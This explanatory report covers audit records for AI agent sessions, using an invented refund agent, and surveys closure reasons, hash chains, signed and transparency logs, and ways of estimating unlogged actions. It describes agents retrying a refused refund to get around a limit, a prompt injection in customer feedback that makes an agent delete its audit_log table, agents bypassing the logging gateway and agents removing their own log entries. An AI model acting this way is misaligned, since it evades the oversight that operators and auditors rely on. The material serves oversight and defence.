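Expiry is much easier to establish, because the harness can compare the time with the limit in the mandate. *AGTP Session Protocol* (Hood, 2026) requires the system that set up the session to keep the official time, so that an agent with a slow clock cannot gain extra minutes. This is another individual Internet-Draft, and it was due to expire on 1 November 2026. The record should include the time limit, the source of the time, the closing time and the last action before closing.

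The recorded reason should also distinguish an absolute time limit from an idle timeout, as RADIUS does. A refund agent that worked until 11:00 may have needed more time, but one that had been idle since 09:40 was probably stuck, and a longer mandate would not help it.

A session can run out of budget before it runs out of time. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer limit the number of tool-use turns an agent takes and the amount it spends on running the model. Without these limits, according to Anthropic, the agent runs until Claude decides it has finished, so that decision is the only ordinary reason for the session to close.

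The toolkit returns an error when a run reaches either limit, even though the limit worked as intended. A manager who counted these errors as faults would overestimate how often the software breaks. The result also includes the model's stop reason from its last message before the error. That field describes only why the model stopped writing that message, so it cannot serve as the reason for closing the session.

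The usual follow-up is to find out why the agent did not finish. Qoder advises developers to look for loops and blocked tools before raising a turn limit. AEGIS bans renewal, so the 7 remaining orders would need a new session or a person to handle them.

### Refused actions and sessions that policy ends

The policy check refused two refunds but the session continued, so those refusals belong in the list of requests and should not affect the closure reason. Some software already separates refusals from closure reasons. Anthropic records a person's decision to allow or deny a tool call as a separate event. In Tessl's published copy of the toolkit's definitions, even a "success" result includes a list of denied permissions. Sato gives each violation of a prohibition one of three outcomes: the software refused the action, suspended the session or sent the matter to a person.

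Hood's draft is less clear about whether a breach of the agent's authority should end the session. One passage lists such a breach among the events that end a short session. A later passage requires the software to refuse the request but lets it continue the session, and recommends ending the session if the breach suggests that someone has compromised it. The second approach suits refunds better. A request for $235 under a $200 limit may be a simple mistake, and ending the session over it would leave dozens of customers waiting.

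Repeated attempts to get around a refusal are more serious. The retailer could have a rule that ends the session if the policy check refuses a refund and the agent then asks for a smaller one on the same order. Only the component that applies the rules can accurately report that this rule ended the session. It should record the rule and its version, the request that triggered it, and the earlier refusals that made it relevant. Before anyone restarts the agent, a person should find out whether a customer's message manipulated it, its instructions were unclear, or the rule was wrong.

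### Revocation

Revocation withdraws the agent's authority before it would have expired. Only the party that gave the instruction to revoke can explain why, though the harness can report when it received the instruction. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a message that one online service can send to another when it revokes a session. The message can identify the initiator as an administrator, a user, a policy or a system, and it has separate fields for an internal explanation and one for the user. In the profile's example, the administrator gets the name and number of the violated policy, while the user reads "Access attempt from multiple regions."

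The initiator and both explanations are optional, so a valid message may record only that the session is over. For an agent's session, the record should require the initiator and the internal reason, because a closure by a security system reacting to a stolen password will need different follow-up from one by a manager reacting to a customer's complaint.

The message also has a field for the time of the revocation, which can be earlier than the message itself. In the specification's examples, the gap is 168 seconds. The refund agent makes a payment about every four minutes, so one more refund could easily go out in that time. Hood's draft has a similar delay, because a long-running session whose agent has lost its credentials ends only at the next request. The record should therefore show when the decision was made, when the harness received it, and any actions in between.

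Revocation must also reach any helper agents. If the refund agent had passed ten orders to a helper, stopping only the refund agent would leave the helper able to pay those refunds. AEGIS requires the software to withdraw all of a session's delegations when the session ends, whatever the reason. When a helper loses its authority, Sato adds an event to the first agent's log, with a field for whether the helper's work was clean, partial or unknown. This is harder with helpers at other companies, because the retailer does not control their software.

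Sato's authority lifecycle events also cover unfinished work and recovery. Suppose the manager revokes the session at 10:20, while a $90 refund is on its way to the payment company. The main events would be:

1. **Revocation.** The software records who or what caused it, why, whether the agent had taken irreversible actions, and whether the work was clean, partial or unknown.
2. **Partial state.** Because the $90 payment is unresolved, the software records the last completed action, the actions that nobody can reverse, the possible ways to undo others and a deadline for a person to decide. It must do this before it confirms that the session has closed.
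3. **Start of recovery.** The software puts a hold on the agent, which blocks any new mandate.
4. **Decision on the unfinished work.** A person chooses to roll it back, complete it, abandon it or defer it, and must sign the decision and give a reason. Completing it requires a named agent and a mandate, which in practice means a different agent, since the first is on hold.
5. **New credentials.** The software replaces the agent's credentials. If the revocation happened because the enforcing software failed an integrity check, an outside service must verify and sign the recovery.
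6. **Return of authority.** The operator or a regulator restores the agent's authority, in full or with new limits. They cannot do so while any unfinished work is undecided or deferred.

Of the agent drafts compared here, this one covers recovery in the most detail, but it has gaps. It requires the partial-state entry only after a revocation, although a refund in transit when the mandate expires at 11:00 is just as uncertain. It allows authority to return only after new credentials or a fresh integrity check, even if the manager revoked the session because the retailer had set the wrong limit. It also treats every change of mandate as a revocation, so raising the limit to $250 would produce the same type of event as stopping a compromised agent, and only the reason and source fields would distinguish them.

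Deleting a session too soon can destroy evidence of partial work. According to Anthropic, when a customer deletes a hosted session, the files it produced are permanently lost, and no later event records how its open workflow runs ended. The retailer should copy those files and wait for the runs to finish before deleting the session.

### Errors and unknown endings

An error ending means that a fault stopped the session. If the harness is still running, it can report the fault, and it should record the error code, the component that failed and the last action with a confirmed reply. RADIUS distinguishes between a fault on one connection, a fault in the server, a server crash and a planned restart. The retailer should not count a planned restart as an error, because it needs no repair.

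Qoder warns that a failed result and a later program crash may describe the same failure, and advises developers to keep both for diagnosis but notify the user only once. The same approach would prevent one failed refund session from being counted twice in the manager's monthly total.

The software platform MemberJunction defines four reasons for closing a session: a user ended it, a cleanup program closed it, the host shut down in an orderly way, or an error occurred. The cleanup reason identifies what closed the session but may hide the original cause. For example, if a refund agent failed at 09:50 and a cleanup program closed its session at midnight, it would be more useful to know what happened at 09:50. In MemberJunction, a blank reason means "legacy/unknown", which combines sessions that closed before the field existed with sessions whose cause nobody could determine.

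If nobody knows why a session closed, entering "unknown" is better than leaving the reason blank or guessing. The person or program that enters it should list the evidence examined and the last time the session was confirmed to be active. Until someone learns more, the retailer should assume that the last payment may have gone through and ask the payment company. Later findings should be added as new, dated entries so that readers can still see what the retailer knew on the first day. A severe crash may leave no closing record, in which case a reader has to detect the missing session by other means.

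### Why one code is not enough

Many of these difficulties come from using one field to record several facts. Suppose the refund agent pays the last customer at 10:59 and the mandate expires before the agent can signal that it has finished. Both "expired" and "goal achieved" are true. If the manager revokes the session after the last payment, "revoked" and "goal achieved" can also both be true. With a single code, the software has to discard one of these facts.

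Existing systems already separate some of the facts about how a session ended. Juniper's *AAA Termination Causes and Code Values* explains that the company's routers log a detailed internal cause beside the standard RADIUS code. Apache Airflow reads the evaluation of a hosted agent's work separately from the session's status, so it can detect a session that stopped normally but failed its task. Sato's one-word decision cannot replace that evaluation, because an agent can stay within its authority and still leave the work unfinished.

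A session audit record should have at least these fields:

- **Trigger:** what ended the session, such as the agent's signal, a time limit, a budget limit, a revocation, a policy rule, an error or an unknown cause.
- **Initiator:** the person, agent or component that set off the ending, with the time of the decision.
- **Goal check:** achieved, not achieved or not checked.
- **Checker:** who or what made that check, and from which evidence.
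- **Unfinished work:** untouched items, actions in flight and the person responsible for each.

Hood requires the party that ends a session to sign a final record with the reason, which would make the initiator field harder to dispute. A manager can sign a revocation, and the policy component can sign when its rules end a session. A crashed harness cannot sign, so the program that later closes the session should sign as itself and should not state the original cause as fact.

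Using several fields takes more work than using a single code, and the fields can conflict. Some conflicts help reveal mistakes, though. If the goal check is "achieved" but the list of unfinished work contains 7 orders, a program can detect the contradiction. With a single code, the same mistake would look like an ordinary success. A manager who wants a simple chart can still count sessions by trigger.

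### Five endings for the refund session

The invented cases below start from the same 40 orders and the same mandate. Each closes in a different way.

| Closing | Trigger and initiator | Goal check | Unfinished work | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:48, goal claimed | Completion signal from the agent | Not achieved: a program found only 37 of 38 refunds in the payment company's list | 1 missing payment; 2 refused requests | Trace the missing payment; staff decide the 2 refusals |
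| 11:00, expiry | Time limit, applied by the harness | Not achieved: 31 refunds confirmed | 7 untouched orders; 2 refused requests | Find out why the agent ran out of time; pass the orders to staff or a new session |
| 10:20, revocation | Shift manager, after a complaint about a wrong amount | Not achieved: 24 refunds confirmed | 1 payment in flight; 13 untouched orders; 2 refused requests | Keep the agent on hold; resolve the payment; review the 24 earlier refunds |
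| 10:05, policy | Policy check, after the agent retried a refused order with a smaller amount | Not achieved: 18 refunds confirmed | 21 untouched orders; 1 refused request | Investigate the retry before restarting the agent |
| 10:32, error | Harness, after it lost contact with the payment company | Not achieved: 26 refunds confirmed | 1 payment without a reply; 11 untouched orders; 2 refused requests | Ask the payment company about the missing reply; restart once the connection works |

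The revocation and the error each leave one payment in doubt, so the retailer has to ask the payment company about it. The agent could resume within minutes after the error, but after the revocation the retailer also has to check the 24 completed refunds, because the wrong amount that led to the complaint may have affected other customers.

The session that ended by policy may be the most worrying because the agent tried to get around a limit, even though no payment is in doubt. In the first case, a record with only "normal completion" would give nobody a reason to look further, and the retailer would probably learn of the missing refund when the customer complained.

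## How can a reader tell whether the record was altered?

Suppose a customer who expected a $180 refund complains of receiving only $80, and the retailer's event log has an entry for $180. The entry can't settle the dispute if someone at the retailer could have changed it that morning. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them. A reader can test for this with a few standard cryptographic techniques, but how far to trust the result depends on who wrote the log and who holds the keys.

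### Who writes the log

An agent that kept its own log could leave steps out, and if it could run commands, it might also change the file later. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, give an example in which someone hides instructions in customer feedback. When a user asks the agent to summarise the feedback, it sends the database a command that deletes a table named "audit_log". (Their AEGIS is a checkpoint for tool calls, not the identity scheme of the same name.)

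A record written by the harness is more reliable than one written by the agent, but the harness often runs on the same machine as the agent's tools, so a command from the agent might alter the log files.

A separate gateway reduces this risk. It is a program on another machine that receives the agent's tool calls, checks them and writes the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one that keeps the keys and the rules off the agent's machine. A manipulated agent cannot easily reach that log, but the retailer's administrators can.

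An outside party, such as the payment company, keeps records that the retailer cannot edit. These records are the best evidence about the money, but they cover only what reaches the outside party. For example, the payment company can confirm 31 payments but has no record of the 2 refusals.

A log that the retailer can rewrite is weak evidence because a regulator cannot tell an altered version from a true one. Even an honest retailer cannot prove that it left the entries unchanged.

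### From a hash to a hash chain

The session audit record identifies the refund rules by a kind of fingerprint called a hash. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, changing one character gives a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The software has to put each entry into a standard form before hashing it, because "order 1004, $80" and "$80, order 1004" state the same facts but have different hashes.

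If a log stores a hash beside each entry, a reader can recompute the hash and compare the two. But anyone who edits the entry can replace its hash too. A hash chain makes this harder by computing each entry's hash from both the entry and the previous hash, so a change to one entry affects every later hash.

This example uses a toy hash to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the order number and the amount in dollars, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0. The table shows a chain of three refunds and what happens if an employee changes the second refund from $80 to $180.

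| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Calculation after the change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: order 1003, $90 | 0 × 7 + 1003 + 90 = 1093 | 093 | 0 × 7 + 1003 + 90 = 1093 | 093 |
| 2: order 1004, $80 changed to $180 | 93 × 7 + 1004 + 80 = 1735 | 735 | 93 × 7 + 1004 + 180 = 1835 | 835 |
| 3: order 1005, $45 | 735 × 7 + 1005 + 45 = 6195 | 195 | 835 × 7 + 1005 + 45 = 6895 | 895 |

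If the employee changes only the amount, the second entry's stored hash is still 735. A reader who recomputes it gets 835 and knows something is wrong. If the employee also replaces 735 with 835, the second entry looks right, but the third entry's stored hash of 195 no longer matches the recomputed value, 895. If the employee replaces that hash too, the chain is consistent again, and nothing in the log shows that it once ended in 195.

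A hash chain therefore exposes someone who can edit a few entries, but not someone who controls the whole log. To catch someone with that control, a reader needs a copy of the last hash that was kept out of their reach. If the gateway had sent the last hash, 195, to the regulator at 11:00, a chain ending in 895 would be plainly false. *aiAuthZ* lets operators fetch the last hash to store in locked storage or a public log. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that without a copy stored this way, nobody could detect a complete rewrite by a privileged user.

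The toy hash has only 1,000 possible values, so the employee could restore the hash to 195 by also changing the third refund to $345. With SHA-256, the number of possible values has 78 digits, so searching for a change that restores the original hash is hopeless.

Removing entries from the end is easier than changing them. Without its third entry, the toy chain ends in 735 and still passes the test. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, found the same weakness when they tested a log with a signed hash chain. Their check caught edits and forged signatures but missed entries removed from the end. A copy of the last hash kept elsewhere would reveal the removal, as would a signed closing record that gives the number of entries.

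### Signatures, Merkle trees and public logs

A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose the gateway signs the last hash, 195. If an employee rewrites the log and the last hash becomes 895, the employee cannot produce a valid signature for 895 without the gateway's private key.

The reader also needs the right public key. Sato requires operators to establish the web address of their public keys through a separate channel that a person has verified. Otherwise a forger could send a false record with an address for false keys, and the signature would appear valid.

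Signatures don't protect a log from whoever controls the private key. A retailer that signed its log with its own key could change the log a month later and sign it again. It would still get the top score on Nian and colleagues' integrity scale, which ranks signatures above hash chains and append-only storage. The scale should have a higher level for logs with a copy outside the retailer's control. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, though, only two had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

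Timing matters as well. If the retailer signed Thursday's log on Friday, the signature would not rule out a change on Thursday evening.

A Merkle tree lets a reader check one entry without having the whole log. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an $80 refund is among the session's 144 entries, the retailer gives the customer that entry and at most 8 hashes. The customer's program computes a root from them and compares it with the signed root. With a hash chain, the customer would also need the later entries, which include other people's refunds. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's agent governance toolkit, includes a log that uses Merkle trees.

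A transparency log is a public, append-only log built on such a tree. The best-known design, Certificate Transparency, exposes wrongly issued website certificates. For a session record, it would work like this:

1. The retailer submits the signed record, or only its hash, to the log's operator.
2. The operator adds it to the tree and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof, the short list of hashes that connects the record to the root.
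3. The operator publishes a signed tree head, which states the tree's current size and root.
4. Independent monitors ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the old tree is the beginning of the new one. An operator who has changed or removed an old item cannot produce a valid proof.

The retailer could still rewrite its database at noon, but the database would no longer match the hash the retailer deposited at 11:00. The next table compares these protections, assuming readers check them.

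| Who makes the change | Hash chain alone | Last hash signed | Last hash also deposited elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can edit a few entries | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone who controls the log but not the signing key | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone who controls the log and the key after the session | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Someone who controls the signing software during the session | Missed | Missed | Missed |

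### Case study: the Governance Audit Record draft

Sato's draft combines most of these techniques. It defines three levels of isolation for the component that enforces the rules and signs the records. At Level 1, the component is a library inside the application, and the application manages the signing key. At Level 2, it runs as a separate process, and the agent's code cannot reach the key. At Level 3, it runs in a protected hardware environment, and the key is tied to that environment. The environment can also prove to outsiders which software it is running, which is called attestation. Every signature carries a label that states the level.

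The draft requires a deposit in a transparency log only at Level 3 and recommends it at the other two levels. These priorities are wrong for a retailer with a Level 1 system, which should treat the deposit as essential because Sato describes it as the main safeguard at that level.

At every level, the software must store the signed session audit record before it confirms to anyone outside that the session has closed. This prevents anyone from closing a session and deciding later whether to write the record. But if the signing service fails at 11:00, the refund session has to stay open until the service recovers, even though the mandate has expired. Version 06 added instructions for the software to raise a critical alert and try again when the service returns. The deployment's other rules determine what the agent may do in the meantime.

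Sato protects the individual steps of a session in two ways. During the session, the software computes a hash for each step from six fields:

hash = SHA-256(session | decision | component | rules | time | previous hash)

The "component" identifies the enforcing software, and "rules" is the fingerprint of the whole rule set. When the session closes, the software also builds a Merkle tree over the complete entries and signs its root.

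The six-field hash omits the rest of an entry, including the specific rule behind a decision. Someone could change the rule cited for refusing order 1017, and the chain of step hashes would still pass. A reader could detect the change using the tree, but only after the session closes and only with all of its entries. Sato describes this gap as intentional, because the short input keeps the hash fast, and leaves open whether a later version should cover more fields. For now, a program watching a live session cannot use these hashes to detect changes to the other fields.

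The draft also overstates what the six-field hash can do. The formula contains no key, so anyone who can rewrite the stored steps can recompute their hashes, as the employee did with 835 and 895. Sato argues that an attacker who could forge the signature on the root still could not repair the chain of step hashes because the two layers use different keys, but the chain doesn't use a key at all. It can reveal accidental damage and careless edits, but only the signature and the outside deposit can protect against a determined forger.

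The tree itself had a flaw until version 05. In version 04, if a level of the tree had an odd number of hashes, the software duplicated the last one to complete the pair. The three refunds in the example would have had the same root as a list of four in which the $45 refund appeared twice, so the same signature would have been valid for both. A careful reader might have noticed two identical entries with the same time, but could not have used the signature to tell which list was genuine.

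Version 05 divides an odd number of hashes unevenly instead of duplicating one. It also puts one marker byte before each entry and a different one before each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. Sato took both rules from Certificate Transparency and compares the old flaw to CVE-2012-2459, a vulnerability in Bitcoin. Version 04 had clarified the tree's rules after independent testing at an IETF hackathon, but the flaw remained. Developers of other formats would do better to adopt an established construction from the start.

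Version 06 corrected the procedure for a compromised signing key. Under the previous version, operators had to sign all the affected records again, which would have broken the draft's own rule against changing them. Operators must now switch to a new key and add an entry that identifies the compromised key and the period affected. If that period ran from 1 to 4 December, the refund record of 3 December would stay unchanged, and auditors would treat it as suspect but not invalid. Operators must also keep their retired public keys available for at least as long as the records, so that people can still check the older signatures.

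An attacker who takes over the signing component is a more serious risk, because the component will sign whatever the attacker wants and the attacker doesn't need to steal its key. Sato acknowledges that such an attacker could sign a record that shows "allow" for a session that broke the rules, or an entry that restores an agent's revoked authority. These forgeries would pass every check in the draft. Sato therefore forbids developers of Level 1 and Level 2 systems from claiming protection against this attack, and relies on hardware attestation at Level 3. Even that may not be enough if attestation only confirms that the approved program started, since an attacker might exploit a bug in the program while it runs.

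### A log that the agent cannot sign

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes AGTP-LOG, a transparency log for agents. The proposal is another individual Internet-Draft, dated 26 May 2026 and due to expire on 27 November 2026. The company that issues an agent's identity, which Hood calls the governance platform, operates the log and signs every entry. The agent cannot access the signing key, and outsiders cannot submit entries. Hood contrasts this with systems in which the audited party helps write its own audit trail.

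Sato's component also signs in place of the agent, so that part of the design is not unusual. AGTP-LOG goes further by making the transparency log part of the basic system, with a receipt that anyone can check, but it records much less of what an agent does. Every log must accept five types of event: an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation. A platform may register more types, but tool calls are not among the required ones. A regulator could use the log to confirm that the refund agent was active on 3 December, but would not find any of the 31 refunds.

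Keeping the key from the agent is also only a partial protection, because the retailer is usually the party under investigation, and a retailer that ran its own governance platform would be auditing itself. Hood acknowledges that a compromised operator could refuse valid entries, backdate others, or show different versions of the log to different readers. Two signed tree heads with the same size but different roots would prove that the operator had kept two versions, but someone would have to obtain both and compare them.

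As a remedy, Hood proposes a witness, an independent party that countersigns the tree heads it has seen. The draft leaves the procedure for witnesses to a later version. For now, a retailer could deposit its records in a log run by an unrelated company and send copies of the tree heads to its auditor.

### The cost of checking and signing

The checkpoint that Yuan and colleagues built also signs its records. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds in a test of 1,000 tool calls through it. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95 percent of the calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent. A chart in the original paper has slightly different values, with a median of 8.1, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. The refund session's 66 tool calls (33 lookups and 33 refund requests) would take about half a second longer in total.

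The measurement includes extracting the call's text, sending it to the gateway and back, classifying it and applying the policy. Yuan and colleagues do not list signing among the timed steps. They ran the test on a local deployment, so a gateway in a distant data centre would add more delay.

Signing on its own is much faster. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measured a median of 0.023 milliseconds to create a signature of the type Sato uses and 0.067 milliseconds to check one. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 0.1 milliseconds to create a different type of signature and less than 0.015 milliseconds to extend a hash chain. In Nguyen and Husain's system, the policy check and the signed log entry together averaged 0.024 milliseconds. Developers ran all of these tests on their own systems, but in each one the cryptography took about 0.1 milliseconds or less.

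The retailer could easily sign each entry in the refund log as the software writes it, because the agent produces only about one every 50 seconds. At the speeds given in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, software could sign all 144 entries in about 3 milliseconds, and an auditor could check them in about 10. Sato's design signs the tree only once per session to avoid delays at high volumes. Those delays may be a problem for a system that takes a very large number of steps per second or has to contact a remote signing service.

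### Intact but wrong

Integrity checks can detect only changes made after the software wrote an entry. If a programming error makes the harness record an $80 refund as $180, the hash chain, the signature and the public receipt all preserve the wrong amount. In the customer's complaint, a matching hash from 11:00 would prove that nobody had changed the $180 entry since then, but the retailer would still have to ask the payment company how much the customer received.

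An intact log may also lack entries for some actions. Yuan and colleagues' checkpoint cannot record a tool call that bypasses it. Nguyen and Husain describe a log that records only allowed actions. In the refund session, it would contain the 31 payments but not the 2 refusals, and it would still pass every integrity check.

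## How can a reader tell whether actions are missing?

An event log is complete if every relevant action has an entry. Integrity checks cannot establish this, because they test only the entries that exist. Suppose the refund agent paid a 32nd customer through a route that avoided the gateway. The gateway would still produce the same 144 entries, hashes and signature as in a session with 31 refunds. A reader who has only the log cannot tell these two sessions apart, and so can never safely call the log complete.

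Zhao proves a general version of this argument. If an agent could break a rule without changing any independent record, no signature, hash chain or outside copy of the hashes can show that it kept the rule. A copy of the last hash reveals later deletions, but not entries that nobody wrote. Financial auditors likewise distinguish *occurrence*, which means that the events in the books happened, from *completeness*, which means that the books include every event.

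Entries can also disappear after the software has written them. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, a service that makes policy checks for agents and stores each decision in a hash chain. In one test, Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the record lost 7 decisions that Oathpost had already sent out, at least one in each run. All five chains still passed verification because they were shorter but their remaining links were intact.

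### Why entries go missing

Many causes are ordinary faults. A harness that crashes at 10:32 leaves no closing record and loses any entries it had not yet saved.

Other entries get lost on the way to storage. Many systems send their log entries over a network to a separate collector so the agent does not have to wait. If the collector is down for too long, the sender stops trying to deliver them. Shaw describes how Open Policy Agent, a program for applying rules, keeps its decision log in memory between uploads and drops the oldest entries when the memory is full. One language model gateway's developers reported that their first audit queue silently lost data in live use.

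When an agent runs a script, one log entry can stand for many actions. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) gave an agent a tool that ran a list of operations in a single call. Theodoro expected the agent to use the tool for 5 to 30 percent of its actions, but the agent used it for 86 percent of its 1,283 actions. The logs had one entry per script, so a single entry in the refund log could stand for 20 payments.

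An agent may also bypass the logging point. If it can run commands and has the payment company's password, it can pay a customer without going through the gateway.

Some harnesses omit entries by design. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found that SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected them all and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had requested. Those calls never ran, but a manager needs a record of such calls to know whether the refund agent tried to exceed its limit.

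Researchers have also observed agents removing entries from their own logs, according to Theodoro.

### Matching openings to closings

The easiest gap to find is a session that opened but has no session audit record. Sato's design produces this record every time a session closes, so either the session is still open, it crashed, or its record has gone missing.

The mandate helps separate these cases. The refund session should have closed by 11:00, so at 11:05 a program could list every session with an expired mandate and no closing record. The program needs a list of session openings that would survive a crash of the harness. The system that issues the mandates can keep this list, since every session needs a mandate.

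A program can also match entries within a session against each other. Sato requires the enforcing software to check its log after every new entry for inconsistencies, such as a change that the agent never declared. In the refund log, the 33 requests should have 33 policy decisions, and the 31 permitted payments should have 31 replies. A reply without a request would show that an entry is missing. A refund that left no entries would pass this check.

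### Gaps in the numbering

Sato's draft also gives every session a number from a counter that never repeats. A reader who finds records for sessions 1202 and 1204 but not 1203 has reason to ask what happened. However, version 06 warns that a gap alone does not prove someone suppressed a record.

The software assigns the number when a session opens but writes the record when the session closes. If session 1203 runs from 09:00 to 11:00 and session 1204 from 09:10 to 09:30, record 1203 will be missing from the list between 09:30 and 11:00. Sato advises readers to wait for a reasonable period and treat a gap as suspicious only if it remains. The draft does not set the period, but the mandate's expiry time is a natural choice.

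Sato also recommends limiting repeated alerts about gaps, because someone who can influence session timing could otherwise create false gaps until staff start ignoring the alerts.

Individual entries can have numbers too. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, has a separate counter for each monitored channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so a lost entry leaves a gap in that channel's numbers. The design still has to assume that nothing important happens on unmonitored channels. Like a hash chain, numbering doesn't reveal entries lost from the end of a list unless a closing record gives the total.

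### Comparing the log with the outcome

A reader can find actions missing from the log by comparing it with records that neither the agent nor the harness wrote. The comparison should run in both directions. For example, a program can check that each payment on the payment company's list has a log entry, to find missing entries, and that each "paid" entry in the log matches a payment on the list, to find false ones.

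A mismatch between an agent's log and another record can have several explanations. Zhao gives a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until another record shows who sent the email. If the refund agent had its own account at the payment company, the retailer could more easily rule out a person as the cause of a mismatch.

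Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison on coding agents. They kept a second record, out of each harness's reach, of the traffic between the harness and its model and of the programs the harness started. They fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 29 of the 30 omissions they introduced into the harnesses' records. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records and found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them.

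Reading the harness's record alone worked much worse. On a different set of 115 altered records, the best language-model reader flagged 49 percent. Another model flagged 85 percent, but it also flagged 42 percent of the unaltered originals. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

If no outside party keeps a list, the retailer can compare its systems before and after the session. Suppose its database had 40 unpaid orders at 09:00 and 8 at 11:00. The status of 32 orders changed, but the log shows only 31 refunds, so at least one change is unaccounted for.

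The end state doesn't show every action either. A lookup changes nothing, and a refund that the agent issued and then cancelled may leave no trace. In Theodoro's main experiment, the end state showed only about 60 percent of the actions that had changed something or sent data out. Theodoro chose tasks with many corrections and deletions, so the share could be very different for refunds.

An entry without a matching action can still be true. While Shaw was causing faults in Oathpost, the service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the software waiting for them. An "allowed" entry in such a log shows that the service approved the action, but the action may not have taken place.

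### Estimating what every log missed

When every available record is incomplete, a method called capture-recapture can estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If 70 percent of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about 70 percent of all the fish.

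The same reasoning works for two logs. Suppose the retailer's agents spent a week updating customer accounts. Log A has 80 of the updates, log B has 70, and 56 are in both.

| | In log B | Not in log B |
|---|---|---|
| **In log A** | 56 | 24 |
| **Not in log A** | 14 | about 6 |

Log B caught 56 of the 80 updates in log A, or 70 percent. If it also caught 70 percent of all the updates, its 70 entries come from a total of 100:

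80 × 70 / 56 = 100

The two logs together contain 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different updates, so about 6 are in neither. Multiplying the number of updates found only in log A by the number found only in log B, then dividing by the overlap, gives the same estimate, 24 × 14 / 56 = 6.

The method estimates how many updates are missing but cannot identify them. It is also imprecise with small numbers. A standard formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 94 to 106 for the total, so anywhere from 0 to 12 updates could be missing. (If the assumptions hold, a method for 95 percent intervals should capture the true value about 95 times in 100.)

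The estimate depends mainly on two assumptions, that the reader has matched entries correctly and that the logs miss actions independently of each other. If a network failure had hidden another 20 updates from both logs, the counts would still be 80, 70 and 56 and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 120.

### Theodoro's live test

Theodoro tested the method on logs that lost entries through real software failures. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions without sharing a counter, one sending its tool calls through a gateway and the other sending them directly to a server. A central service kept the true list of actions, which Theodoro used only to score the estimates.

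The estimates used three incomplete records: the programs' own reports of their calls, the access logs of the gateway and the server, and the end state of the affected systems. The reports and the access logs each passed through a separate relay. In the main condition, Theodoro shut down both relays at the same moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run lasted about two minutes and had 316 to 353 actions. On average, 6.8 percent of a run's actions, or about 23, were in none of the three records.

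The estimator combined the reports and the access logs into one list and used the end state as the second. The rest of the calculation was the same as for the customer accounts. Theodoro also widened the interval because an outage removes many entries at once.

The 95 percent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97 percent. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 before the analysis, mostly because calls went out late or the test programs weren't ready. If the excluded runs count as failures, the rate falls to 90 percent. Theodoro had set a target of at least 90 percent, allowing for chance variation. The 277 retained runs met that target, but the result for all 300 was not enough to show that the method met it.

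Excluding runs does not appear to have made the method look better than it is. According to the test laptop's power log, most of the excluded runs happened close to a period of sleep or while the battery was running low. Of the 23 excluded runs, 20 had left full records, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of those.

The estimate of how many actions were missing was typically off by about 4, but the typical interval was 32 actions wide, more than the average number missing. A reader could learn roughly how many actions were missing, but not whether it was 15 or 30.

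When Theodoro removed the end state and used only the two kinds of log, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the same 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Both logs had lost entries in the same outage, so their overlap gave almost no information about what both had missed. Logs with relays that fail at different times might do better, but the experiment did not test them.

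This is one experiment on one laptop, with replayed sessions and nobody trying to hide anything. The runs also reused many of the same sessions, so they provide less evidence than 277 independent runs would.

### When the estimate fails without warning

In four earlier studies, Theodoro took complete logs from live agents and deleted entries in different ways. The table shows how often a 95 percent interval contained the true count.

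| Problem | With the problem | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries by what the action did | 89 percent for office tasks, 40 percent for infrastructure tasks | 95 percent for both with exact identifiers |
| A script tool whose operations no log lists | 76 percent | 95 percent without the tool |
| A log loses all of a script's entries together | 47 percent | 95 percent if it loses them one at a time |
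| Entries disappear in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 56 percent | 95 percent with a wider interval |
| The logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end state does not show | 19 percent | 95 percent with equal losses |

These failures were not visible in the estimates. In the case with a 19 percent success rate, the intervals were barely wider than usual. Theodoro ran the last two tests in the table after seeing earlier results, so they are weaker evidence than planned tests, but the drops are large.

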